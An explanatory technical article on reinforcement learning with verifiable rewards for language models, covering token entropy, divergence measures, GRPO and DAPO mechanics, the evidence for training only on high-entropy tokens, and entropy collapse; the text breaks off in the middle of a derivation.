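# High-Entropy Tokens and Sparse Updates in Reinforcement Learning of Language Models

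## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and three meanings of "sparse"

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the program marks each one right or wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine its output, to make right answers more probable. Mathematics and programming problems suit the method because their answers are easy to check. In the slides for a lecture course on the subject, Lambert gives OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of reasoning models trained this way.

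Reinforcement learning can improve a language model greatly. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, raised the open model Qwen2.5-32B's score on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students (AIME) from near zero to 50 percent. Yet researchers who compare a model before such training (here the base model, even if it was already fine-tuned) with the same model afterwards (the RL model) keep finding that little has changed, and they call the change sparse. Depending on the researcher, "sparse" can mean that training needs only a small share of the tokens, that the two models disagree at only a few places in a text, or that only a small share of their stored numbers differ.

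### Tokens, entropy and divergence

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary commonly holds 100,000 tokens or more. Given some preceding text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one, called the next-token distribution. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This process is called autoregressive generation, and a complete response generated this way is a rollout. Each place in the response where the model generates a token is a position. Because each drawn token becomes part of the model's input for the next one, a different token early in a rollout can change everything after it.

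How uncertain the model is at a position is a matter of how widely it spreads the probability. The usual measure is Shannon's entropy, which Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, apply position by position:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.056 nats. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.693 nats. Entropy is zero when the model is completely certain, and about 11.5 nats when probability is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens. Entropy can be read as average surprise. In the first example, the rare token would be very surprising (4.6 nats), but the average stays low because that token turns up only about once in a hundred draws.

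Strictly speaking, a "high-entropy token" is a token at a high-entropy position. Wang and colleagues point out that the entropy depends on the whole distribution, not on the token drawn, so the same word can have high entropy in one sentence and almost none in the next.

Entropy describes one model. To compare two, a researcher gives both of them the same preceding text and asks how far their next-token distributions differ. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution q from a distribution p is

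KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the RL model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.51 nats with the base model as p and the RL model as q, but 0.37 nats with the two swapped, so it depends on the direction of comparison. It also has no upper limit, and is infinite if q gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability under p.

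The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both difficulties by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

In the example this comes to 0.10, whichever model comes first. *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the JS-symmetrization of distances* (Nielsen, 2019) proves that the value cannot exceed log 2. For every token, the average m is at least half of p, so the ratio p/m is at most 2 and its logarithm is at most log 2. The same holds for q. Two models reach this limit only when there is no token to which both give some probability.

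*Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, uses JS instead of KL for these reasons and also because KL may be undefined when the two models keep different sets of tokens. This can happen because generation software often discards the least likely tokens before drawing one. The study treats a JS value above 0.1 as high, so the example above is almost exactly at the threshold.

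Neither high entropy nor high divergence implies the other. If the base model and the RL model both give the same two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, each model has an entropy of 0.693, and the JS divergence between them is zero. If the base model instead gives the two tokens 0.99 and 0.01, and the RL model gives them 0.01 and 0.99, each model is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.056. The JS divergence is then 0.64, close to its maximum.

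### One training step, and how supervised fine-tuning differs

Most work on RLVR uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a variant of an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second network, often about as large as the language model, to estimate the expected score. GRPO removes this network and uses the average score of several answers to the same question as the estimate. *DeepSeekMath* still scored the answers with a reward model, a network trained to judge quality. RLVR replaces the reward model with a correctness check and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

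A step begins with a question and a group of rollouts, 64 per question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DAPO*. The checker gives each rollout a reward R, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

If one of four rollouts is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Scoring wrong answers as −1 instead of 0, as *DAPO* does, gives the same advantages because the normalisation removes the scale. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the step.

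The algorithm then gives every token in a rollout the advantage of the rollout. If the right answer runs to a thousand tokens, all thousand get +1.73: the step that cracked the problem, the commas, and any blunder that the model later corrected. For each token the algorithm computes the gradient, the direction in which to move the weights so as to make that token more probable after the text before it, and multiplies it by the advantage. It can treat the tokens separately because, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* recalls, the log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Nothing in this procedure marks out the tokens that mattered. (Equal advantages still do not produce equal gradients, since a token that already had a probability near one leaves little to push.)

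A safeguard limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. Let r be the probability of a token under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The algorithm maximises the clipped objective

J = average over tokens of min[ r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ]

where clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) replaces any r outside the range by the nearest end of the range. The usual ε is 0.2. A token from the right rollout that had a probability of 0.5 when the model wrote it thus earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.6, and a token from a wrong rollout draws no further penalty once it has fallen below 0.4. At the first update after sampling every r equals 1 and the clipping has no effect. It therefore had little to do in *DeepSeekMath*, which made a single update per batch, and more in *DAPO*, which made sixteen.

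The original GRPO also subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from a reference model, to keep the RL model near its starting point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that more recent work sometimes omits this penalty. DAPO, the GRPO variant that most of the token-level studies use, omits it too. It also averages over all tokens in a group instead of rollout by rollout, discards questions on which every rollout in the group gets the same score, and raises the upper clipping limit.

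Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is older and simpler than reinforcement learning. The developer supplies example texts, and the algorithm makes each of their tokens more probable. Shao and colleagues describe both SFT and GRPO with one formula, in which the update is a sum of token gradients, each multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 in SFT, but in GRPO it depends on the advantage and can be negative, so the model also learns from its failures.

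SFT and RLVR also differ in where the training text comes from. SFT examples may come from people or another model, and may contain wording that the model being trained would hardly ever produce, whereas in RLVR the model trains on its own rollouts. Comparisons of SFT with RL usually involve both differences at once. In one intermediate method, a developer samples rollouts, keeps only the correct ones and fine-tunes the model on those, which is supervised training on text that the model wrote.

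### Three claims about sparsity

Wang and colleagues make a claim about how much of the gradient is needed for training, based on a comparison between two training runs. Models trained with the gradient from only the most uncertain fifth of the tokens did as well as models trained on every token, or better.

*Sparse but Critical* uses "sparse" to describe changes in a model's outputs. It claims that the base model and the RL model have almost the same next-token distribution at most positions of a response. The evidence comes from comparing the two models, taken from the start and end of one training run, on a fixed text.

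*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) centers on a measurement of the model's weights, not its text. This measurement, update sparsity, is the share of weights that are the same before and after training. Mukherjee and colleagues found that most weights were the same. The models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format accurate to two or three significant digits, and the paper counts two values as the same if they differ by no more than 0.00001. A sparse update in this sense does not make a sparse model, since the unchanged weights are still present and still used.

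The three claims are that few tokens matter, that few outputs change, and that few weights change. None of them entails another, as a toy model can show. Its responses have ten positions, with a choice between two tokens at each, and it has ten weights. Nine of the weights each set the preference at one position other than position 4. The preference at position 4 is the sum of those nine weights and the tenth, b.

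Suppose the reward depends only on the token at position 4, and the algorithm uses only that token's gradient. All ten weights feed position 4, so this one token's gradient raises all ten, which also raises the preference at every position.

If the reward also requires the other nine preferences to stay where they were, position 4 still pushes all ten weights upward, and the gradient from each of the other nine tokens has to pull that token's own weight back. Without the token at position 7, for example, the weight for position 7 would drift. The only solution that meets both requirements raises b and restores the rest. The trained model differs from the original in one weight and at one position, but training needed the gradient from all ten tokens.

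The number of weights that change also doesn't determine how many outputs change. If we replace b with the sum of 1,000 weights, the same run changes 1,000 of the 1,009 weights but still affects only the output at position 4. If we instead add one weight that feeds every position to the original ten, and change only that weight, every output changes.

As in the first toy run, a real language model uses the same weights at every position, so an update computed from one token can in principle change the output at any position. If outputs stay the same at most positions, that is an empirical finding about these models and needs a separate explanation.

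There is also some evidence that the three kinds of sparsity are distinct in practice. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) discusses on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own responses and a stronger teacher model supplies a training signal at every token. Earlier work cited in the paper found that this method also concentrates weight changes in a small subset of the weights. Weight changes can therefore be sparse even when the training signal covers every token, although the result leaves open whether distillation needs the signal from all of them. *Sparse but Critical* found that a DAPO-trained model differs from its base model at many positions where the base model had low entropy. The tokens that suffice for training therefore overlap only partly, at best, with the positions where the trained model differs.

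Some authors argue for a causal link. According to *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), output changes are sparse because the gradient concentrates on low-probability tokens, and the tokens whose probability rises most over training are indeed improbable. This may well describe how such training runs go. But the claim about output changes is still different from the claim about high-entropy tokens, because an improbable token can occur at a position where the model is nearly certain. In the first example above, the token with probability 0.01 occurs at a position with an entropy of only 0.056.

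## Training only on the high-entropy tokens

In June 2025, Wang and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team and Tsinghua University tested the effect of excluding from DAPO training the tokens that the model predicted with little uncertainty. They first counted these tokens.

### A census of a million tokens

The group had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with about eight billion weights, answer the problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and computed the entropy at more than a million positions. The entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64 percent of the positions and exceeded 0.672 at only a fifth. If only two tokens are possible, an entropy of 0.01 means that the less likely one has a probability of about 0.13 percent, so the model had practically no choice at half the positions. An entropy of 0.672 corresponds to almost exactly a 60–40 choice.

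Wang and colleagues calculated the average entropy of each token that occurred more than 100 times and picked out the hundred highest and the hundred lowest. The highest-entropy group contains words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", and words that open a mathematical argument, such as "suppose", "assume" and "define". The lowest-entropy group consists of word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) repeated the analysis with an older model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on over 4,000 responses and found the same kinds of tokens in both groups.

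Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because words like "however" and "suppose" seem to send the reasoning down a new path. The census doesn't show that they do, because a model can give similar probabilities to "thus" and "therefore" even when the choice doesn't affect the reasoning that follows.

### Different temperatures at different positions

The group therefore intervened on the uncertain positions while the model was writing. Generation software divides each candidate token's score by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. The group used one temperature at positions with entropy above 0.672 and another at all other positions, and varied one while holding the other at 1.

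Lowering the temperature at the high-entropy positions reduced the AIME scores much more than lowering it at the other positions. Raising it moderately at the high-entropy positions improved the scores, while raising it elsewhere hurt them and could make the model write nonsense. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model benefits from uncertainty at the high-entropy positions.

Part of the contrast, however, is simple arithmetic. Doubling the temperature turns a 60–40 choice between two tokens into about 55–45, but it turns a 99–1 choice into about 91–9. A long response contains thousands of positions where the model is at least 99 percent certain, so doubling the temperature at all of them would ruin the response even if no high-entropy token ever affected an answer. The loss from lower temperatures is better evidence because it shows that the model does worse when it takes its first choice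 too often at uncertain positions, but it doesn't show which of those positions matter.

### What training does to the pattern

To track how token entropy changes during training, Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen3-14B base model with standard DAPO on all tokens. They used the final model to generate 16 responses to every problem in six mathematics benchmarks. They then ran the base model and checkpoints saved during training over these same responses, and for each model marked the 20% of token positions where that model's entropy was highest.

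At the end of the run, after 1,360 steps, 86.67 percent of the top positions were still those of the base model. This overlap is well above chance, since two unrelated selections of a fifth of the positions would share 20 percent, or 40 percent if both excluded the half that is nearly certain. In the paper's figures, most of the drift away from the base model comes in two drops, from 98.70 to 93.04 percent between steps 112 and 160 and from 93.03 to 87.45 percent between steps 800 and 864, with almost no movement between them, although the paper describes the drift as gradual.

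The size of the entropy changes follows the same pattern. When the group sorted positions into bands by base-model entropy, the highest bands gained the most entropy and the lowest hardly changed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, reports a small independent check on 32 mathematics prompts with 64 tokens each. The rank correlation between a token's entropy and how much training changed it was 0.95, and the most uncertain tenth of the tokens accounted for 70.3 percent of the total change. This is supporting evidence at most, because the check covered only 2,048 tokens from one training run.

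### The masked objective

If training acts mainly on the uncertain positions anyway, the gradients from the other positions may be dispensable. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a single factor to DAPO's clipped objective:

J = (1/N) Σ 1[H ≥ τ] · min[ r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)·A ]

The sum runs over all N tokens in a group of responses. The new factor 1[H ≥ τ] equals 1 if the entropy H at the token's position reaches the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm sets τ for each batch so that a chosen share of the batch's tokens, 20 percent in the main experiments, lies at or above it. The masked tokens, those below τ, contribute no gradient of their own but stay in the response. The model still has to generate them, later tokens still depend on them, and the checker still marks the complete answer.

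Because one threshold applies to the whole batch, some responses keep a larger share of their tokens than others. Suppose a batch has two responses of 1,000 tokens each, and 400 tokens are kept. If the model was confident throughout the first response and only 50 of its tokens reach the threshold, the other 350 come from the second. The first response then provides half of the text but only an eighth of the kept tokens. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) object in *CreditFilter* that such a rule favours long, hesitant and often wrong responses, while a short, confident and correct one can lose all its tokens. The training script that Wang and colleagues released applies the threshold to small batches of 32 responses, using entropies computed with the current weights.

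### Results by model size

The main experiments compare DAPO on all tokens with DAPO on the top 20 percent, starting from three Qwen3 base models. Both versions used the same set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, the same settings and a limit of 20,480 tokens per response. Scores are the percentage of correct answers over 16 attempts at each problem. Each cell below lists the score for all tokens first, then the score for the top 20 percent.

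| Base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 55.83 → 63.54 | 45.63 → 56.67 | 66.59 → 70.69 | 5,849 → 7,227 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.21 → 50.42 | 38.13 → 42.92 | 61.40 → 64.39 | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.33 → 34.58 | 25.42 → 26.25 | 53.71 → 54.23 | 4,022 → 5,508 |

The largest model, at 32B, gained 7.71 points on the 2024 competition and 11.04 on the 2025 one. The 14B model gained 5.21 and 4.79, and the 8B model gained about one point on each. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a scaling trend and suggest that the smallest model lacks the capacity to benefit from wider exploration. The gains were concentrated in competition problems. The 32B model had little room to improve on MATH500, where it already scored 94 percent. It had more room on Minerva, where it scored 46 percent, but gained only 0.12 points. Masked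 training also produced longer responses at every model size.

The share of tokens used for training made little difference within a wide range. With the 8B model, 10, 20 and 50 percent gave similar scores. With the two larger models, 10 percent did slightly worse than 20, and using every token did clearly worse. The group also ran the reverse experiment on the 8B model, training on only the 80 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy. It scored far below the other runs, although it used four times as many tokens as the main 20 percent run.

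Wang and colleagues also tested the method on programming problems and on a model outside the Qwen family. They ran their 32B models, which had trained only on mathematics, on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The versions trained on the top 10 or 20 percent of tokens by entropy beat the version trained on all tokens, though accuracy varied so much between checkpoints that they smoothed the curves. The other model was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Its base version got about 1 percent of the training problems right and soon lapsed into repetition, so they first fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct answers written by Qwen3-32B. The version trained with the mask again scored higher, but both versions scored so low on AIME that they call the result less convincing.

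### How much a single pair of runs can establish

The paper reports no random seeds or repeated runs, so each comparison appears to use only one trained model per setting. Its most striking results come from tests with 30 problems each, so a single problem accounts for 3.3 points.

Each score is based on 480 answers (16 attempts at each of 30 problems), so sampling alone gives it a standard error of at most 2.3 points. The standard error of the difference between two scores is at most 3.2 points. The 32B model's gains are well above that maximum, the 14B model's are about one and a half times it, and the 8B model's are indistinguishable from zero.

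Scores also vary from one training run to another, and more attempts at the test do not reduce this variation. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with ordinary DAPO three times, changing only the seed that orders the training problems. The standard deviation between runs was 5.0 points on AIME 2024 and 3.2 on AIME 2025. If it were the same for the 32B model, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 7.1 points on AIME 2024 and 4.5 on AIME 2025. The 7.71-point gain on AIME 2024 would then be within ordinary variation, while the 11.04-point gain on AIME 2025 would still stand out. Three runs on a smaller model give only a rough estimate of this spread, but no better one is available for the original experiment.

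The 32B and 14B models also improved on all six tests. This makes sampling luck a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out a lucky training run, which would raise all six scores together. According to Zhao and colleagues, the published baseline score for the 8B model comes from its best checkpoint. Choosing the best of many checkpoints on a 30-problem test inflates the score, and the inflation is larger for a run whose accuracy fluctuates more.

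### Later attempts with the same mask

Zhao and colleagues also repeated the masking experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base, where the original study found no clear benefit. With the released script, the masked model scored 30.2 percent on AIME 2024 and 23.6 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 24.4 and 17.7 percent for DAPO on all tokens. The two tied on MATH500. Each score comes from a single run and is averaged over the last three checkpoints. Besides the mask, the script uses a training checker that accepts mathematically equivalent answers, a warm-up phase, and a different weight decay, unlike their DAPO run.

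When they applied only the selection rule to their own DAPO settings, the result reversed. A threshold across the whole batch of rollouts gave 19.3 and 14.9 percent on the two AIME tests and cut the MATH500 score from 83.0 to 74.1. Selecting the top fifth within each response instead gave 32.2, 26.3 and 82.5 on the same tests. In these runs, whether tokens were selected across the batch or within each response made a bigger difference than whether masking was used at all.

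The benefit largely disappears on smaller and older models. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, ported the original masking code to their own training system and tested three Qwen2.5 models on AIME and AMC, another American competition series. The mask slightly lowered the average score of the 1.5B model (from 12.15 to 11.64 percent) and the 3B model (from 18.53 to 17.86), but raised that of the 7B model (from 29.05 to 29.88). On AIME alone, it lowered all three models' scores. The experiment used a single seed and limited responses to 4,096 tokens. Responses averaged only about 1,100 tokens, so the experiment was unlikely to show any benefit that depends on long reasoning.

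The clearest failure outside text is on problems with pictures. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Is Not Enough*, reproduced the advantage of training on the top 10 and 20 percent of tokens by entropy on AIME 2024. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, on geometry and other illustrated problems. Training on all tokens gave an average score of 57.11 percent over seven tests, against 56.54 for the top fifth and 56.50 for the top two fifths. To explain this small loss, they added noise to each image and measured which next-token distributions changed most. The top fifth by entropy contained only 59 percent of the top fifth by this measure. Seeing a picture clearly can make the model more certain of a token, so an entropy threshold can exclude tokens that depend on the image.

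On-policy distillation, where a teacher model supplies the training signal, offers a partial parallel. *TIP* (2026) found that training on only the more uncertain half of the tokens matched or beat training on all of them on most tests, with gains on the MATH benchmark from 76.7 to 78.6 percent for a small Qwen3 model and from 71.0 to 74.0 percent for a Llama model. Training on smaller shares often did worse than training on all tokens, which suggests that some low-entropy tokens also provide useful signal.

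Most of these comparisons come from papers that propose a competing method and include the mask as a baseline. *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025), for example, reports that weighting tokens gradually by entropy beats the mask's hard cutoff in every configuration tested. Researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the baseline, so the mask's failures deserve some of the same caution as its original success. Apart from the Llama results, nearly all the evidence also comes from Qwen models.

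### Better tokens or more entropy

The original study did not test training on a random 20 percent of the tokens. Without that comparison, matching full training with only the high-entropy tokens doesn't show that those tokens are special, because a random fifth might work as well. Later work suggests this is a serious possibility. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a random fifth of the tokens and reached 42.60 percent, against 43.55 for all tokens. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, kept each token with probability one half and doubled the weight of the kept tokens, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Over five runs with Qwen3-8B, this matched GRPO on all tokens.

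Training on a random subset of tokens works because the subset's gradient points, on average, in the same direction as the full gradient. This cannot easily explain a large gain over full training, or the collapse of the run on the lowest-entropy 80 percent of tokens. For those results, which tokens are used must matter, unless the gains were luck.

Studies that directly compared training on high-entropy tokens with training on random ones reached different results. On AIME 2024, Jin and colleagues found that high-entropy tokens worked clearly better at every share of tokens they tried. Li and colleagues, in a second set of experiments with repeated runs, found almost no difference in the average over four tests: 34.39 percent for all tokens, 34.35 for high-entropy tokens and 33.70 for random ones. On AIME, however, training on high-entropy tokens gave a score of 1.84 percent, compared with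 5.83 for all tokens and 8.12 for random ones. High-entropy tokens did best on the easier MATH problems. This pattern is nearly the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues obtained from the same base model with the released script. Li's and Zhao's groups used different training problems, numbers of rollouts and marking rules, and neither group's results explain why the other's differed.

Dropping tokens from training may help almost regardless of which ones are dropped. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school word problems and selected tokens by how far their distributions departed from the group average. Training on the selected tenth scored 66.23 percent and training on the other nine tenths scored 60.62 percent, compared with 57.45 percent for ordinary GRPO, which uses all the tokens. Since both subsets beat the full set, either masking itself helps or the full-token run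 was a poor one.

Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that a model with high entropy keeps trying different solutions, and so keeps finding correct ones to learn from. In their runs, the 20 percent mask kept average entropy higher than the 10, 50 and 100 percent versions did, and training on the lowest-entropy 80 percent of tokens reduced it sharply. They also conjecture, but did not test, that supervised fine-tuning generalises less well than reinforcement learning because it destroys the model's flexibility.

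Higher entropy did not always come with higher scores. The 8B model had higher entropy with the 20 percent mask than with the 10 or 50 percent mask, but scored about the same. In the rerun by Zhao and colleagues, the average entropy of the DAPO run on all tokens climbed above 3 nats, equivalent to an even choice among 20 tokens at every position, and that run did worse on AIME than the run with the released mask. Too little entropy also seems harmful. When the same group reversed their own weighting scheme so that the most certain tokens counted most, entropy fell to 0.01 nats and the AIME 2024 score fell to 17.6 percent. The run on the lowest-entropy 80 percent of tokens may therefore have failed as much because it lost exploration as because those tokens lack information.

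The masked models in the original study also wrote longer responses, which can themselves raise scores on hard problems. But in the rerun, with the threshold applied within each response, a quarter of the answers on AIME 2024 hit the limit of 20,480 tokens without reaching a result. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the mask removes the small updates that teach a model to finish, because the tokens that close an argument and state the answer usually have low entropy. Separating these explanations would require training on all tokens while holding entropy and response length at the level of the masked run, and repeating both versions with several seeds. The original study doesn't include this comparison.

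## Why the policy gradient acts mostly where the model is uncertain

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, but Wang and colleagues found that training on all tokens changed entropy far more at positions where the model was uncertain than where it was confident. Much of this difference comes from the softmax function, regardless of which tokens matter to the answer.

### The gradient at a single position

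Logits are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. If z(v) is the logit of token v, the log-probability of the token a that the model drew is

log p(a) = z(a) − log Σ exp z(v)

Raising z(a) slightly raises the first term by the same amount and the second by p(a) times that amount, for a net slope of 1 − p(a). Raising the logit of any other token v affects only the second term, for a slope of −p(v). The gradient with respect to the logits is therefore

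g = e(a) − p

where p is the list of all the probabilities and e(a) is a list with 1 in the place of token a and 0 everywhere else. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* derives the same expression for a simplified form of GRPO. If training could move the logits directly, one step would change them by η·A·g, where A is the advantage and η the step size.

The squared length of g is 1 − 2p(a) + Σ p(v)². Averaged over the model's own draws, this comes to

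E|g|² = 1 − Σ p(v)²

which is also the chance that two independent draws at the position would give different tokens. It is 0.02 where the model gives two tokens 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.5 at an even choice. With equal advantages, the expected squared gradient is thus 25 times as large at the uncertain position.

Ranking positions by this quantity differs slightly from ranking them by entropy, because a long tail of improbable tokens adds a lot to the entropy but very little to the gradient. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over a thousand others. The entropy is 1.88 nats, well above the 0.69 of an even choice between two tokens, but the expected squared gradient is only 0.36.

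### From gradient to probability

A long gradient doesn't guarantee a large change in what the model does. With only two tokens, the step raises the logit of the drawn token by ηA(1 − p), where p is its probability, and lowers the other logit by the same amount. The gap between them grows by 2ηA(1 − p), and each unit of gap is worth p(1 − p) in probability. For a small step, the drawn token's probability therefore changes by

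Δp ≈ 2p(1 − p)² · ηA

| Probability of the drawn token | Length of the gradient | Change in probability per unit of ηA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.40 | 0.02 |

The rare token's gradient is twice as long as that of a token from the even choice, but its probability rises less than a tenth as much, because the softmax curve is nearly flat where the probability is close to 0. The rare token is also drawn only once in a hundred times. Over all draws, the average size of the change in probability is 0.25 at the even choice and 0.0004 at the 99–1 position, a ratio of more than 600.

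Still, rare draws supply almost all of the gradient at a confident position. If two tokens have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the less likely one accounts for about 99 percent of the gradient's expected squared length. A mask that keeps only high-entropy positions removes these rare draws along with the routine tokens.

Researchers disagree about whether that is a loss. Lv and colleagues contrast the case for training on uncertain positions with a warning from other researchers that improbable tokens, with their large gradients, can destabilise training. They propose a Relative Surprisal Index that compares the drawn token with the entropy H at its position:

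RSI = 1 + log p(a) / H

The index is zero when a token is exactly as surprising as the average draw at that position, as both tokens are when the choice is even. The rare token at the 99–1 position has an index of about −81. Lv and colleagues train only on tokens whose index falls within a band around zero, and report gains of two to three points over GRPO on competition problems. The band deliberately excludes extremely surprising tokens, which an entropy mask excludes as a side effect.

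### How clipping restrains improbable tokens

Clipping puts rare tokens at a further disadvantage. With the usual limit of 0.2, a rewarded token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20% from its starting value. *DAPO* gives the example of a token at 0.01, which can rise only to 0.012, and one at 0.9, whose limit of 1.08 is above the maximum probability of 1. The upper limit never applies to a token that starts above 0.833.

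Rare tokens also reach the limit sooner. In the two-token case, the relative rise in probability per unit of ηA is 2(1 − p)², which is 1.96 when p = 0.01 and 0.5 when p = 0.5, so the rare token reaches the limit about four times as fast. Consistent with this, *DAPO* reports that tokens that hit the upper limit had a mean probability below 0.2.

DAPO's remedy, clip-higher, raises the upper limit to 0.28. The token at 0.01 can now reach 0.0128, and these increases compound from one batch of rollouts to the next. If a token were rewarded in every batch and always rose exactly to the limit, it would need 22 batches to climb from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one. (The limit stops only the token's own gradient, so updates from other tokens can still raise its probability further.) DAPO leaves the lower limit at 0.2 because a wider one would let training push the probabilities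 of unlikely tokens toward zero. Adding clip-higher increased entropy and raised the AIME 2024 score from 36 to 38 percent.

A two-point gain in a single sequence of runs is weak evidence about accuracy, but the effect on entropy is better supported. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested both limits with random rewards. These carry no information about the right answer, so any consistent drift in entropy has to come from the algorithm. Clipping at the upper limit lowered entropy, and clipping at the lower limit raised it. The experiments used a small Qwen2.5 model for random rewards and a somewhat larger one for real rewards, and averaged three runs of each. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) likewise reports that a higher upper limit helped retain entropy in prolonged training.

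### Entropy collapse

DAPO introduced clip-higher to prevent entropy collapse, a rapid fall in the model's average token entropy early in training. After a collapse, the rollouts for a question can be nearly identical. They then tend to earn the same reward, in which case the model learns nothing from the question.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured the collapse in 11 base models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. They trained the models on mathematics and programming without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Within a run, accuracy R on validation problems closely followed

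R = −a·exp(H) + b

where H is the average token entropy and a and b are constants fitted to the run. For Qwen2.5 models, a fit to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an error of about one percentage point. The formula puts a ceiling of b − a on accuracy, at zero entropy. Cui and colleagues conclude that training trades entropy for accuracy until the entropy runs out.

The fit is close, but it doesn't show that the loss of entropy produces the gain in accuracy, because two curves that both change quickly and then level off will fit many simple formulas. Cui and colleagues got the same curve from three training algorithms, but they acknowledge that other set-ups have shown different entropy patterns. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained two Qwen2.5 models with six objectives on the same 8,000 problems, one run each, and found that ranking the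 objectives by final accuracy did not give the same order as ranking them by entropy. One objective drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, and its 7B model still scored 71.0 percent on MATH500, compared with 77.2 percent for the best.

Yu and colleagues also found that failed responses had higher token entropy than successful ones in all 12 trained models. Average entropy can therefore fall because the model fails less often, which is harmless, or because it loses alternative ways to reach a right answer.

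### The covariance account

Why entropy falls at all is a separate matter from what the fall costs. Cui and colleagues explain it with a formula for the effect of a small change Δz in the logits at one position:

ΔH ≈ −Cov[ log p(v), Δz(v) ]

The covariance weights each token v by its probability. Entropy falls when the update raises the logits of likely tokens relative to those of unlikely ones, and rises in the opposite case.

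For a change to a single logit, the formula gives an exact threshold of exp(−H). According to *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), rewarding a token lowers entropy if its probability is above this threshold and raises entropy if it is below, while a penalty has the opposite effect. At a position with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.325 and the threshold is 0.72, so rewarding the first token sharpens the distribution and rewarding the second flattens it. The index proposed by Lv and colleagues is zero at this threshold. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise splits the entropy change into the advantage and a factor that depends only on the token and its position, so the model's probabilities determine whether rewarding a token would raise or lower entropy before the reward is known.

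These opposing effects would cancel on average if likely and unlikely tokens led to right answers equally often. At a position with two tokens, the expected push on the first token's logit is

η·p₁·p₂·(A₁ − A₂)

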